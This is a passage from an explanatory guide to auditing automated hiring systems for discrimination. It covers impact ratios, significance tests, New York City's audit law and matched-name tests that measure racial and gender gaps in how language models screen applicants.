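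The tolerances are judgments, and the last column lists who has to defend them. The table also sets out in advance what the employer does when two norms conflict. If the accountants grade 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women as qualified, a perfect selector passes the test in the third row and fails the one in the fourth. The employer then reviews the grades and the list of requirements to check whether any of the other 70 women could do the job, rather than advancing 45 men and 45 women.

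## Comparing selection rates among real applicants

An employer that keeps records of its applicants can calculate how often each group passes its screening. The calculation takes minutes, but deciding whom to count takes longer and is where most mistakes happen.

### The applicant pool and the decision

The pool should contain everyone who applied for the same job in the same period, including people rejected immediately because of their answer to a yes-or-no question on the form. If the data include only applications that reached the scoring model, the checker can't see any harm caused by the form. People who withdrew before a decision should be counted separately. Someone who applied three times should count once, because the usual significance tests treat every entry as a different person.

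For the junior accounting job, "advancing" could mean passing the form, scoring at least 60 or getting an interview. The choice matters because small gaps multiply across stages. If women pass each of four stages at 90% of the men's rate, no single stage looks alarming, but the impact ratio for the whole process is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The safest approach is to calculate the ratio both for each stage and for the whole process from application to interview.

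The checker also needs to know each applicant's group. This information usually comes from voluntary questions about sex, race and so on, with the answers stored where neither the recruiter nor the scoring system can access them.

### Ratios and significance

Take a job with 600 applicants, 400 men and 200 women. The system advances 80 of the men and 30 of the women:

men's selection rate = 80/400 = 20%

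women's selection rate = 30/200 = 15%

impact ratio = 15% / 20% = 0.75

The ratio is below 0.8, the US warning level. But chance alone could produce a gap of this size. If the employer had picked its 110 people by lottery, the two rates would still have differed somewhat. The two-proportion z-test compares the observed gap with the gap that a lottery typically produces:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

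Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for all applicants, 110/600 or 18.3%. The denominator is 0.0335, so z is 0.05/0.0335, or 1.49. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens in about 5% of lotteries. A lottery would produce a gap at least as large as this one about 14% of the time, so this gap is not significant.

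A confidence interval is more informative, because it gives the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. A standard approximation is:

range = impact ratio × e^(±1.96s), where s = √(1/30 − 1/200 + 1/80 − 1/400) = 0.196

The table shows both calculations for this pool, a pool ten times as large, and a third pool with a ratio above 0.8.

| Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio | z | 95% range for the ratio |
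|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 400 | 30 of 200 | 0.75 | 1.49 | 0.51 to 1.10 |
| 800 of 4,000 | 300 of 2,000 | 0.75 | 4.72 | 0.66 to 0.85 |
| 2,000 of 4,000 | 1,800 of 4,000 | 0.90 | 4.48 | 0.86 to 0.94 |

With 600 applicants, women's true rate could be anywhere from half of men's to slightly higher than men's. An employer that treats "not significant" as a pass misunderstands the test, since the same rates would be significant with a little over 1,000 applicants. The third pool easily clears the four-fifths threshold, but chance is a very poor explanation for its gap, and 200 more women would have advanced if women had been selected at the men's rate.

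The ratio can also make a large difference look small when a system advances nearly everyone. If it rejects 2% of men and 10% of women, women are five times as likely to be rejected, but the impact ratio is 0.92.

### Intersections and small groups

The same calculation should cover combinations of groups, because separate figures for race and sex can hide a gap. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which contains the city's rules for hiring audits, includes a worked example with about 2,600 applicants. In that example, the impact ratio is 0.98 for women and 0.95 for Asian applicants, but 0.88 for Asian women.

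Combining race and sex also makes the groups smaller. The lowest ratio in that example is 0.79, for Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The difference between their selection rate and that of white men, the group with the highest rate, has a z-score of only 0.9. If a group of 17 and a very large group both had a true selection rate of 50%, the small group's observed rate would fall below four-fifths of the large group's about 17% of the time.

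Checking many groups makes false alarms more likely. Thirteen independent tests at the 5% level have a nearly even chance of producing at least one. A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. In the city's example, Black applicants advance at 44% and white applicants at 52%, a ratio of 0.84 with a z of 2.6. That gap would be clearly significant if it were the only comparison, but with six racial groups compared with white applicants, it narrowly misses the corrected threshold. Dismissing such a gap would be unwise, and the sensible response is to collect a few more months of data.

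### Comparing errors

If the employer has a credible judgment of who was qualified, it can also compare error rates. Suppose two accountants grade all 600 applications without seeing names or scores, and find 100 qualified men and 50 qualified women. The system advanced 70 of those men and 25 of the women, so its false-negative rates are 30% for men and 50% for women (z = 2.4). It also advanced 10 of the 300 unqualified men and 5 of the 150 unqualified women, so its false-positive rate is 3.3% for both groups.

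The selection rates for the same people were inconclusive because most applicants in both groups were unqualified and had little chance of advancing, which made the difference between the groups' overall rates smaller than the difference among qualified applicants. As described in the previous section, a system usually can't equalize every such measure at once, so the employer has to decide beforehand which ones it will act on.

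### The four-fifths rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court applied it to a company that required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. The Court held that the requirements were unlawful, regardless of the company's intent, because they disproportionately excluded Black applicants and had no significant relation to job performance.

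In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, agencies will generally regard a group's selection rate "as evidence of adverse impact" if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate (quoted in Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*). The rule never defined illegal discrimination, and the EEOC has described it as "merely a rule of thumb".

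The EEOC is now abandoning the guidelines. At its request, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel reviewed them in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 9, 2026). The opinion concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they make employers liable for unequal results regardless of likely intent, and so push employers toward decisions based on race. Under this reading, disparate impact matters only when it shows a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The opinion still accepts statistics as evidence of intent, and it does not address age discrimination, which a separate statute covers.

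According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the rescission had gone to the White House for review. If the EEOC keeps to this timetable, the four-fifths rule will stop being EEOC guidance in January 2027.

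Selection rates will still matter legally after the guidelines are withdrawn. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still rely on it, according to the National Law Review. Courts may also keep consulting the guidelines. The 0.8 threshold was always rough, and employers don't need an agency's endorsement to keep using it as a trigger for closer inspection.

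### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* made impact ratios compulsory for some employers. Since July 2023, an employer in the city may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and a summary of the results is public.

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor reports each group's impact ratio against the most selected group. A tool that only gives scores has no selections to count, so the auditor uses the median score of the whole sample:

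scoring rate = share of a group's applicants who score above the overall median

impact ratio = the group's scoring rate / the highest group's scoring rate

Using the median lets an auditor work without knowing the employer's cut-off, but few employers advance half of their applicants. The previous section's two groups with equal averages but unequal spreads would have a ratio of 1.0 at the median, because half of each group scores above the average. At a cut-off of 75, their ratio is about 0.14. An analysis titled *Local Law 144* (2023) used theoretical examples to show that the metrics the city was proposing for scoring tools underestimate bias.

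The audits cover only race, ethnicity and sex, so a tool that rejects most older applicants, or most people who use screen readers, can still get good results. They don't have to include error rates. No minimum ratio applies, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. Auditors may also omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided they publish its size and selection rate. In the city's example, this exemption covers the 17 Native American women, who have the only ratio below 0.8.

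*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also notes that an auditor may examine the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. The result can depend heavily on that choice, as the four-stage example shows.

Many employers can also conclude that the law doesn't apply to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score and the recruiter's opinion equal weight is outside that definition. Employers make this judgment themselves, so an outsider who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company broke the law. *Null Compliance* (2024) takes its title from this problem.

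Gerchick and colleagues searched for every audit published up to early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, always for race or for a combination of race and sex. Some of these low ratios may be due to chance, since an audit can contain more than 20 ratios and those for small groups vary a lot. In addition, 54% of audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, as the rules require. Auditors had evidently chosen different comparison groups.

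When too few real applicants are available, the rules allow test data, and about 16% of the audit reports used it. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so their audits didn't test the tool at all.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Because all 32 companies had published something, this comparison can't show how many employers ignored the law altogether.

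The city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. But according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller identified. Their firm, DCI Consulting, conducts such audits and so has an interest in how strictly the city enforces the law. Rejected applicants rarely know which tool scored them, so a system that relies on their complaints will probably miss most violations.

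The law takes its racial and sex categories from the EEO-1, an annual report on the makeup of large companies' workforces. The EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish that report, and *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (NPR, 2026) reported on December 8 that the commission had voted 2–1 to do so. The city may now have to write its own categories.

### Missing and guessed demographic data

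Some applicants don't state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected had such gaps. In several audits, the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. Auditors usually drop these people from the calculation, which is harmless only if they resemble the applicants who gave the information.

A checker can find out how much the missing answers could matter. Let x be the number of applicants whose group is unknown. Gerchick and colleagues assign all of them to one group at a time and calculate the lowest and highest selection rates that group could have:

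selected / (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

If the other groups' rates stayed the same, 70% of the reported impact ratios could actually have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers instead spread them across groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the share fell to 28%.

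An employer can do better than outside researchers, because it knows which of the unknown applicants advanced. Add 60 people of unknown sex to the pool of 600, and let 12 of them advance. The ratio is lowest if those 12 are men and the other 48 are women:

(30/248) / (92/412) = 0.54

It is highest if the 12 are women and the 48 are men:

(42/212) / (80/448) = 1.11

So a tenth more applicants, all of unknown sex, are enough to make the direction of the gap uncertain. The extremes are improbable, but an employer that reports only 0.75 makes the figure seem more precise than it is.

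The alternative is to guess group membership, for example from first names. Random errors in the guesses usually make a gap look smaller. If the guesses are wrong for 10% of men and 10% of women in the original pool, the group labeled "women" contains 180 women and 40 men. Its selection rate is 35/220, or 15.9%, and the rate for the group labeled "men" is 75/380, or 19.7%. The ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.81, so the system now passes the four-fifths test.

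Nonrandom errors in guessing applicants' race can exaggerate a gap in selection rates. If a hiring system penalizes distinctively Black names, a method that guesses race from names will identify the Black applicants the system penalizes and miss those with other names. The estimate will then overstate the gap for Black applicants as a whole. An employer that has to guess should check its guesses against applicants who reported their race, and measure errors separately for those who advanced and those who didn't.

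### Pooled jobs and self-selected applicants

Combining several jobs gives larger numbers, but it can create a gap, as combining departments did at Berkeley, or hide one. In this example, women's selection rate is three-quarters of men's in both jobs:

| Job | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 (60%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Accounting | 60 of 300 (20%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 0.75 |
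| Both together | 120 of 400 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 1.00 |

The gap disappears from the total because a larger share of the women applied for the job that was easier to get. A checker can avoid this error and still use the larger combined sample by comparing men and women within each job, then adding up the results. At the warehouse's overall rate of 50%, 100 of its 200 female applicants would have advanced, but 90 did, a shortfall of 10. In accounting, the shortfall is 6. The Mantel–Haenszel test divides the total shortfall of 16 by the amount that chance would typically produce, about 5.9, to give a z of 2.7.

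New York's rules permit the pooling that causes the problem. A vendor can combine data from many clients and many jobs in one audit, and each client that contributed data can then publish that audit. Gerchick and colleagues found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted what appeared to be the same audit results for tools from HireVue, a video-interview company. Employers choose their own cut-offs, so an average across employers is weak evidence about any one of them.

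Selection rates also depend on who decided to apply. For example, a posting might ask for five years' experience, and men who lack it might apply anyway while most women who lack it don't. Suppose 200 men apply, 100 of them experienced, and 120 women apply, 100 of them experienced. The system rejects everyone without the experience. It advances 50 of the experienced men but only 40 of the experienced women, because it penalizes something in the women's applications. The overall rates are 25% for men and 33% for women, so an audit would report a ratio of 0.75 and identify men as the disadvantaged group.

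The experienced women have a good complaint that the audit missed. Some of the women who didn't apply may have one too, if the job doesn't need five years' experience, but they aren't in the data. Comparing the applicants with the people in the area who could do the job may reveal that qualified women didn't apply, though it requires a reliable estimate of who those people are.

### A vendor's test of its own model

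Comparing hiring models on the same real applicants is valuable because differences between applicant pools can't affect the results. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models. All of its authors worked for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and one of the ten was Eightfold's own product, Match Score, which it had trained on past hiring data. The other nine were general language models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, with no extra training for the task.

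The researchers used about 10,000 pairings of real candidates with jobs from 2023 and 2024. Software removed names, locations and other personal details from the résumés. Each model then scored how well the candidate suited the job, and the researchers used its median score as the cut-off. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful candidate gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Random scoring would give an AUC of about 0.5.

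| Measure | Match Score | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.74 to 0.77 |
| Lowest impact ratio, gender | 0.933 | 0.850 to 0.997 |
| Lowest impact ratio, race | 0.957 | 0.640 to 0.809 |
| Lowest impact ratio, race and gender combined | 0.906 | 0.603 to 0.773 |

Match Score did better on everything except gender, where GPT-4o and one other model had ratios closer to 1. The results are slightly inconsistent, because the detailed figures include a ratio of 0.897 for Native American men, below the reported minimum of 0.906.

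The racial gaps in the language models' scores should be taken seriously. Llama 4 Maverick put 66% of Asian candidates above the cut-off but only 47% of Hispanic candidates. Some of the main reported ratios are less certain. GPT-4o's ratio of 0.774 for race comes entirely from Native American candidates and, with a margin of error of 0.071, could be above 0.8. The next-lowest group had a ratio of 0.841. Reporting only the lowest ratio gives the most weight to the smallest groups, whose results are the noisiest.

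Match Score's cut-off also let through between 60% and 70% of almost every group, presumably because many candidates tied at the median. Ratios tend to be closer to 1 when a system advances most people, so an employer that interviews only the top 5% can't assume it would get a ratio of 0.957.

The definition of success is a larger problem. Candidates counted as successful if they reached an on-site interview, an offer or a hire. Recruiters make these decisions, so an AUC of 0.85 means that Match Score's ratings often matched recruiters' choices, not that the people it rated highly did the job well. Its lead over the language models is unsurprising, because it was trained on earlier decisions of this kind and they were not. If recruiters could see Match Score's ratings when they chose whom to interview, the ratings would also have influenced the outcomes they were later used to predict.

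In Eightfold's favor, a model that had copied a strong racial preference from recruiters would probably not have produced such even selection rates by race. The study is reasonable evidence that a specialized model can match recruiters' choices better than 2024 and 2025 language models did, with smaller racial gaps at the median. But Eightfold sells the specialized model and supplied the data, so a buyer should ask for the same comparison on its own applicants, at its own cut-off.

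### Past hiring decisions as the truth

Like the managers' ratings in the previous section, recruiters' past decisions can be wrong, and an audit that treats them as the truth can't detect the errors. If recruiters advanced 80 of 100 qualified men and 50 of 100 qualified women, a system that copies them exactly appears to reject no one wrongly. Making a system more accurate by that standard would only make it match the recruiters' decisions more closely, including their errors.

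Job performance is a better standard, but the employer never observes it for the people it rejected. One remedy is to interview a small random sample of low-scoring applicants, with interviewers who don't know the scores. This takes time, and some of the interviews will go badly, but it is one of the few ways for an employer to learn whether its cut-off is excluding good applicants. Blind grading of rejected applications takes less time, although the graders can see only what is on paper.

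### What a gap leaves unexplained

An impact ratio measures a difference in outcomes. The law firm Ogletree points out that this analysis is a statistical method, not a legal theory of discrimination. The same figures can support a claim of either intentional discrimination or disparate impact.

If a hiring system advances 20% of men and 15% of women, the difference could have several causes. The system might deduct points for career gaps, require a certificate that fewer of the female applicants hold, or give lower scores to women's names. The scoring might also be even-handed, but the parser might lose part of a work history when someone has changed surname. An employer would respond to each cause differently, and whether it could justify the career-gap rule or the certificate is a separate question.

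In the Eightfold study, no model was given applicants' names, yet the language models still scored racial groups differently. The résumés may have contained other proxies for race, or the groups may have differed in relevant experience. The ratios can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

A checker can compare only similar applicants, such as those with the certificate. If the gap in selection rates closes, the certificate accounts for it statistically, but the job may not need the certificate, and some applicants may not have had a fair chance to get one. Adjusting for too much can also hide unfairness. If everyone faces the same cut-off, a comparison of applicants with the same score will show no gap, even if the system deducted five points from every woman when calculating the scores.

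Real applicants also differ in many ways that nobody recorded, and those differences could always explain a gap in selection rates. To find out whether a woman's name lowers the score, the checker has to submit the same application under a man's name.

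## Testing with applications that differ only in who the applicant seems to be

In a matched-application test, the checker submits applications that are identical except for a signal of a protected attribute, usually the applicant's name, and compares the decisions. Because the checker chooses which name goes on each application, only the names can cause a consistent difference. Economists developed this method, which they call a correspondence experiment, to study human recruiters. Most tests of language models are based on the economists' designs.

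### Experiments on human recruiters

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. Most ads got four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, one résumé had a name typical of White Americans, such as Emily Walsh, and the other had a name typical of Black Americans, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. A White-sounding name raised the chance of a callback about as much as eight more years of experience did.

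A better résumé also seemed to help applicants with Black-sounding names less. The callback rate rose from 8.5% to 10.8% for White-sounding names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding ones, and chance could easily explain the smaller increase. A test that used résumés of only one quality level would have missed this.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 84,000 applications to 108 very large companies for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. Within 30 days, the companies contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively White names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names. The gap is 2.1 percentage points after adjusting for other résumé details. The impact ratio of 0.92 passes the four-fifths rule, but the gap is about twelve times what chance would typically produce.

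Discrimination varied widely between companies, which the average doesn't show. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women were contacted at almost exactly the same rate overall, but some companies favored men and others favored women.

A recruiter who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so experiments with human recruiters also vary schools, past employers and layout at random. Over thousands of applications, those differences average out. A language model allows a cleaner comparison because it has no record of the previous application if each is sent in a separate request. It can therefore judge the same text twice with only the name changed.

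### Building the pairs

Suppose an employer wants to test the model that scores its junior accounting applicants, which has a cut-off of 60. The checker first needs base résumés, and many of them should score close to 60, where a small penalty can change the decision. Excellent résumés could pass even with the penalty, so a test that used only those could miss the bias.

Real applications are the best starting point for these tests. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) used the files of 801 people who had applied for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including transcripts of their video interviews. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) instead assembled profiles from lists of real schools and employers and matched them to about 6,000 real postings for entry-level jobs. An employer testing its own system should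 use its own posting, because a result averaged over thousands of jobs may not hold for a particular job.

The checker next chooses names to signal each applicant's group. Each group needs several names, and the checker has to confirm that readers connect them with the group. Bertrand and Mullainathan took names from Massachusetts birth records and then asked 30 people about each one. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are much more common among Black Americans but which many people did not recognize as Black names.

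If the hiring system uses a language model, the checker can ask the model what race and gender each applicant seems to be. When Gaebler and colleagues did this, the models named the intended race and gender more than 90% of the time in most cases. Keita and colleagues signaled race through names, club memberships and similar details. Their models almost always recognized the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions of a résumé, but recognized the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the White versions 8% of the time, usually answering that they could not tell. A comparison with the "White" versions in that study is therefore closer to a comparison with applicants whose race isn't apparent.

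The rest of the application must stay the same, but nothing in it can contradict the name. A résumé for "Greg" that mentions a women's college would make the result hard to interpret. Gaebler and colleagues replaced pronouns, titles and colleges, and removed references to a husband or wife.

Some auditors save time by having a language model write both versions. Yashwant and colleagues warn that when the model changes the signal, it may also change how qualified the applicant seems. In their method, one step writes a neutral résumé and a later step adds the signal, with instructions to leave the qualifications unchanged. It is safer to swap the name mechanically and have a program confirm that nothing else differs, as Keita and colleagues did for the parts of their résumés that were supposed to match.

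The checker then runs every application through the same prompt. Gao and colleagues told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to a phone screen. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero. Their prompt gave the employer's name, the job title, the location and the date, but not the duties or requirements, so the models had less information than a real screener would. An employer should test with the prompt, parser and cut-off it uses in hiring, since results can change with the format of the test. It should also count refusals and unusable answers for each group, because dropping them could hide a difference.

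### Why only the disagreements count

Each pair has four possible outcomes. Let a be the number of pairs in which the system advances both applications, and d the number in which it rejects both. Let b be the number in which it advances only the White-sounding name, and c the number in which it advances only the Black-sounding name. With n pairs in all:

White-sounding names' rate = (a + b)/n

Black-sounding names' rate = (a + c)/n

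callback gap = (b − c)/n

The pairs in a add equally to both rates and cancel out, and the pairs in d add to neither. Pairs with matching decisions therefore don't show which name the system prefers. They still affect the size of the gap, because they count toward n.

Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 pairs through GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. It advanced only the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the Black-sounding name in 443:

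callback gap = (953 − 443)/24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

McNemar's test checks whether chance could produce such a split. If the model had no preference, each of the 1,396 discordant pairs would be like a coin toss, and about 698 would favor each name. The typical chance deviation from 698 is half the square root of 1,396, or about 18.7. The actual count of 953 is 255 above 698, which is 13.6 times that deviation. The test statistic is the square of this number, and it has a simple formula:

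(b − c)²/(b + c) = 510²/1,396 = 186

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. A common version of the formula subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, to correct for counts being whole numbers, and also gives about 186.

The two-proportion test from the previous section ignores the pairing, so it treats differences between résumés as noise and would give a z of about 8 instead of 13.6. Pairing removes that noise because both names appear on the same résumé.

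In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, employers treated the two groups equally in 88% of ads, but nearly always because they called nobody back. In the remaining ads, employers favored the White-sounding names in 111 and the Black-sounding names in 46. Applying the same formula to these two counts gives a statistic of about 27.

### Pairs that share a posting

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but Gao and colleagues made four pairs for each posting. If something about a posting leads the model to favor one group, it may do so in all four pairs, and the test would count one piece of evidence four times.

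In the extreme case, where the four pairs from a posting always come out alike, the correct statistic would be a quarter of the calculated one. For GPT-3.5-turbo, that would be about 47, still far too large to plausibly be due to chance. A weaker result might no longer be distinguishable from chance. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash had 926 pairs favoring White-sounding names and 1,016 favoring Black-sounding ones, a statistic of 4.2. A quarter of that is about 1, which often occurs by chance.

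The standard remedy is to treat all the pairs from one posting as a cluster. Gao and colleagues drew 6,006 postings at random from their 6,006, allowing repeats, and kept each posting's pairs together. They recalculated the gap, repeated this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results, which for GPT-3.5-turbo ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points. Ignoring the clusters gives the same range, so the pairs from each posting must have been nearly independent in this case, but a checker can't know that beforehand.

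Applications that share a name also form a cluster, because a few unusual names could produce much of a gap. Bertrand and Mullainathan's result stayed significant when they allowed for this. Gao and colleagues clustered only by job posting.

An employer can use similar arithmetic to decide how many pairs it needs. The specification for the accounting job allowed a callback gap of one percentage point in either direction. If about 6% of pairs are discordant and the true gap is small, the margin of error is roughly:

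margin = 1.96 × √(0.06/n)

With 300 pairs, the margin is 2.8 points, so the test could not show that the system meets the standard. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 2,300 pairs, and reducing it to half a point takes about 9,200. Each pair requires only two requests, but the pairs need to come from many different base résumés, because 9,200 pairs made from 20 résumés still form only 20 clusters.

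### Results across 14 models

GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 percentage points is almost the same as the 2.1-point gap among employers reported in Kline and colleagues' original article. Gao and colleagues describe GPT-3.5-turbo's gap as larger than the employers' gap, which they give as 1.6 points. The resemblance is partly a coincidence, because the employers contacted 24% of applicants and GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91%. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected about 10% of applicants with Black-sounding names and 8% of those with White-sounding names.

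The table covers all 14 models. A positive gap means the model advanced White-sounding or male names more often, and "ns" marks a gap whose 95% range includes zero. The share advanced and the share of discordant pairs come from the test of race.

| Model | Share advanced | Race gap (points) | Discordant pairs | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 5.8% | +1.92 |
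| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 (ns) | 7.4% | +0.11 (ns) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 (ns) | 11.7% | −0.68 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 (ns) | 3.7% | −0.53 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 (ns) | 9.5% | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | 8.1% | −0.03 (ns) |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | 6.9% | no result |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | 3.8% | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | 2.3% | −0.18 |
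| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | 4.1% | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | 9.2% | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | 5.6% | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | 5.9% | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | 15.2% | −0.84 |

Of the 14 models tested, all but GPT-3.5-turbo came out in 2024 or later, and none of those 13 significantly favored White-sounding or male names. Nine favored Black-sounding names, or seven after correcting for the number of models tested, which removes Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast. Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between generations of models, probably because developers changed their post-training.

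The results for the later models are solid, but the reversal depends on a single 2023 model, GPT-3.5, so it is too simple to say that 2023 models favored White men. Gaebler and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and found that it rated women and minority applicants moderately higher, as did most of the other seven models they tried. Their models read whole application files, summarized them and then scored them from 1 to 5, which is a different task from answering yes or no to a short profile. The two teams may also have used different releases of GPT-3.5.

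Post-training is a plausible cause of the later results, but Gao and colleagues didn't compare any model before and after it. Release date can't fully explain the results, because Meta released both Llama models in 2024, and the smaller one had the largest race gap in the table while the larger one's was close to zero.

The results for GPT-oss-120b call for caution because it advanced 13% of applicants in the test of race but 45% in the test of gender. Swapping names can hardly explain a gap this large, so something else probably differed between the two runs.

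Older studies more often found a preference for White-sounding names. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan found that three embedding models significantly favored White-associated names in 85% of statistical comparisons and female-associated names in only 11%. Those models rank résumés by how similar their text is to the job posting, so the finding doesn't directly contradict later tests of chat models. Results since then have been mixed. According to Keita and colleagues' review, one study found that a GPT model scoring about 361,000 résumés gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men, and another found less gender and racial bias in recent models. Wilson and Caliskan's study is good evidence about the models they tested, but it can't show how a system sold today will behave.

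### What a gap of zero leaves open

GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had a race gap of −0.14 points, with a 95% range from −0.48 to +0.21. That whole range is within the one-point tolerance for the accounting job, so the result rules out any sizable average preference in this setup. This makes it much better evidence than a small test that fails to find a difference.

But changing the name still changed the decision in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4%, a higher share than for GPT-3.5-turbo. The changes nearly canceled out, with 871 favoring the White-sounding name and 904 the Black-sounding one. Equal treatment, as defined earlier, requires the same decision for each applicant under either name, and an average difference of zero doesn't establish that.

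Some of those disagreements may have nothing to do with names. Keita and colleagues note that even at a temperature of zero, the same input can produce different outputs. A checker can test for this by submitting each application twice under the same name. If about 7% of those decisions also change, the system is unstable for reasons other than names. If almost none do, the particular names matter even though neither group gains on average.

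An average gap of zero can also hide opposite preferences in different jobs. In Kline and colleagues' experiment, for example, some companies favored men and others favored women. The checker should therefore calculate the gap for each type of job as well as for all jobs together.

### Preferences for Black or female applicants

A system that prefers Black or female applicants violates equal treatment just as much as one that prefers White or male applicants, since in both cases someone loses a place because of their name. Kline and colleagues say an employer engages in disparate treatment if its decision depends on an applicant's perceived race or sex, whatever the motive.

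These preferences can be large. When men and women had identical profiles, Claude 3 Haiku advanced about 28% of the women and 22% of the men. The impact ratio is 0.79, so its decisions on a pool of equally qualified men and women would fail the four-fifths test, with men as the disadvantaged group.

A model's small preference for Black applicants is a poor way to reduce disadvantage. Someone who cares more about that aim than about ignoring group membership might still welcome it, since human recruiters have so often had the opposite preference. But the model's preference helps people whose names it associates with a group, regardless of what disadvantages they have faced, and its size depends on which model the vendor uses. Nobody at the employer chose it or has to defend it. Dropping needless criteria for everyone, as discussed earlier, would be a better way to reduce disadvantage.

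### Names and wording in salary estimates

Keita and colleagues found higher salary estimates for male versions of résumés, but the male and female versions also differed in wording, so this result needs more careful interpretation than one from a simple name swap. They tested five mostly older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral), each in two roles: a regular recruiter and a senior HR expert with fairness training.

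The gap appeared in all ten combinations of model and role, and ranged from $756 for GPT-4o-mini to $2,715 for Llama, both in the senior role. Describing the model as trained in fairness did not reliably narrow the gap. Each résumé also had versions for six racial or ethnic groups, and the differences between these groups were much less consistent. In the regular role, 19 of 30 comparisons between racial groups were significant for GPT-3.5 and none were for Llama.

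A typical male version might call the applicant a "technical lead" and the female version a "people manager". To separate such wording from the name, title and pronouns, Keita and colleagues took 300 of their 2,484 résumés and tried all four combinations, including a man's name with the female wording and a woman's name with the male wording. The total gap then splits into two parts:

total gap = effect of name, title and pronouns + effect of wording

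The results below are percentages of the average salary for the original female versions. A positive number means the estimate was higher for the male name or wording.

| Model and role | Name, title and pronouns | Wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, regular | −0.41 (ns) | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| DeepSeek, regular | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
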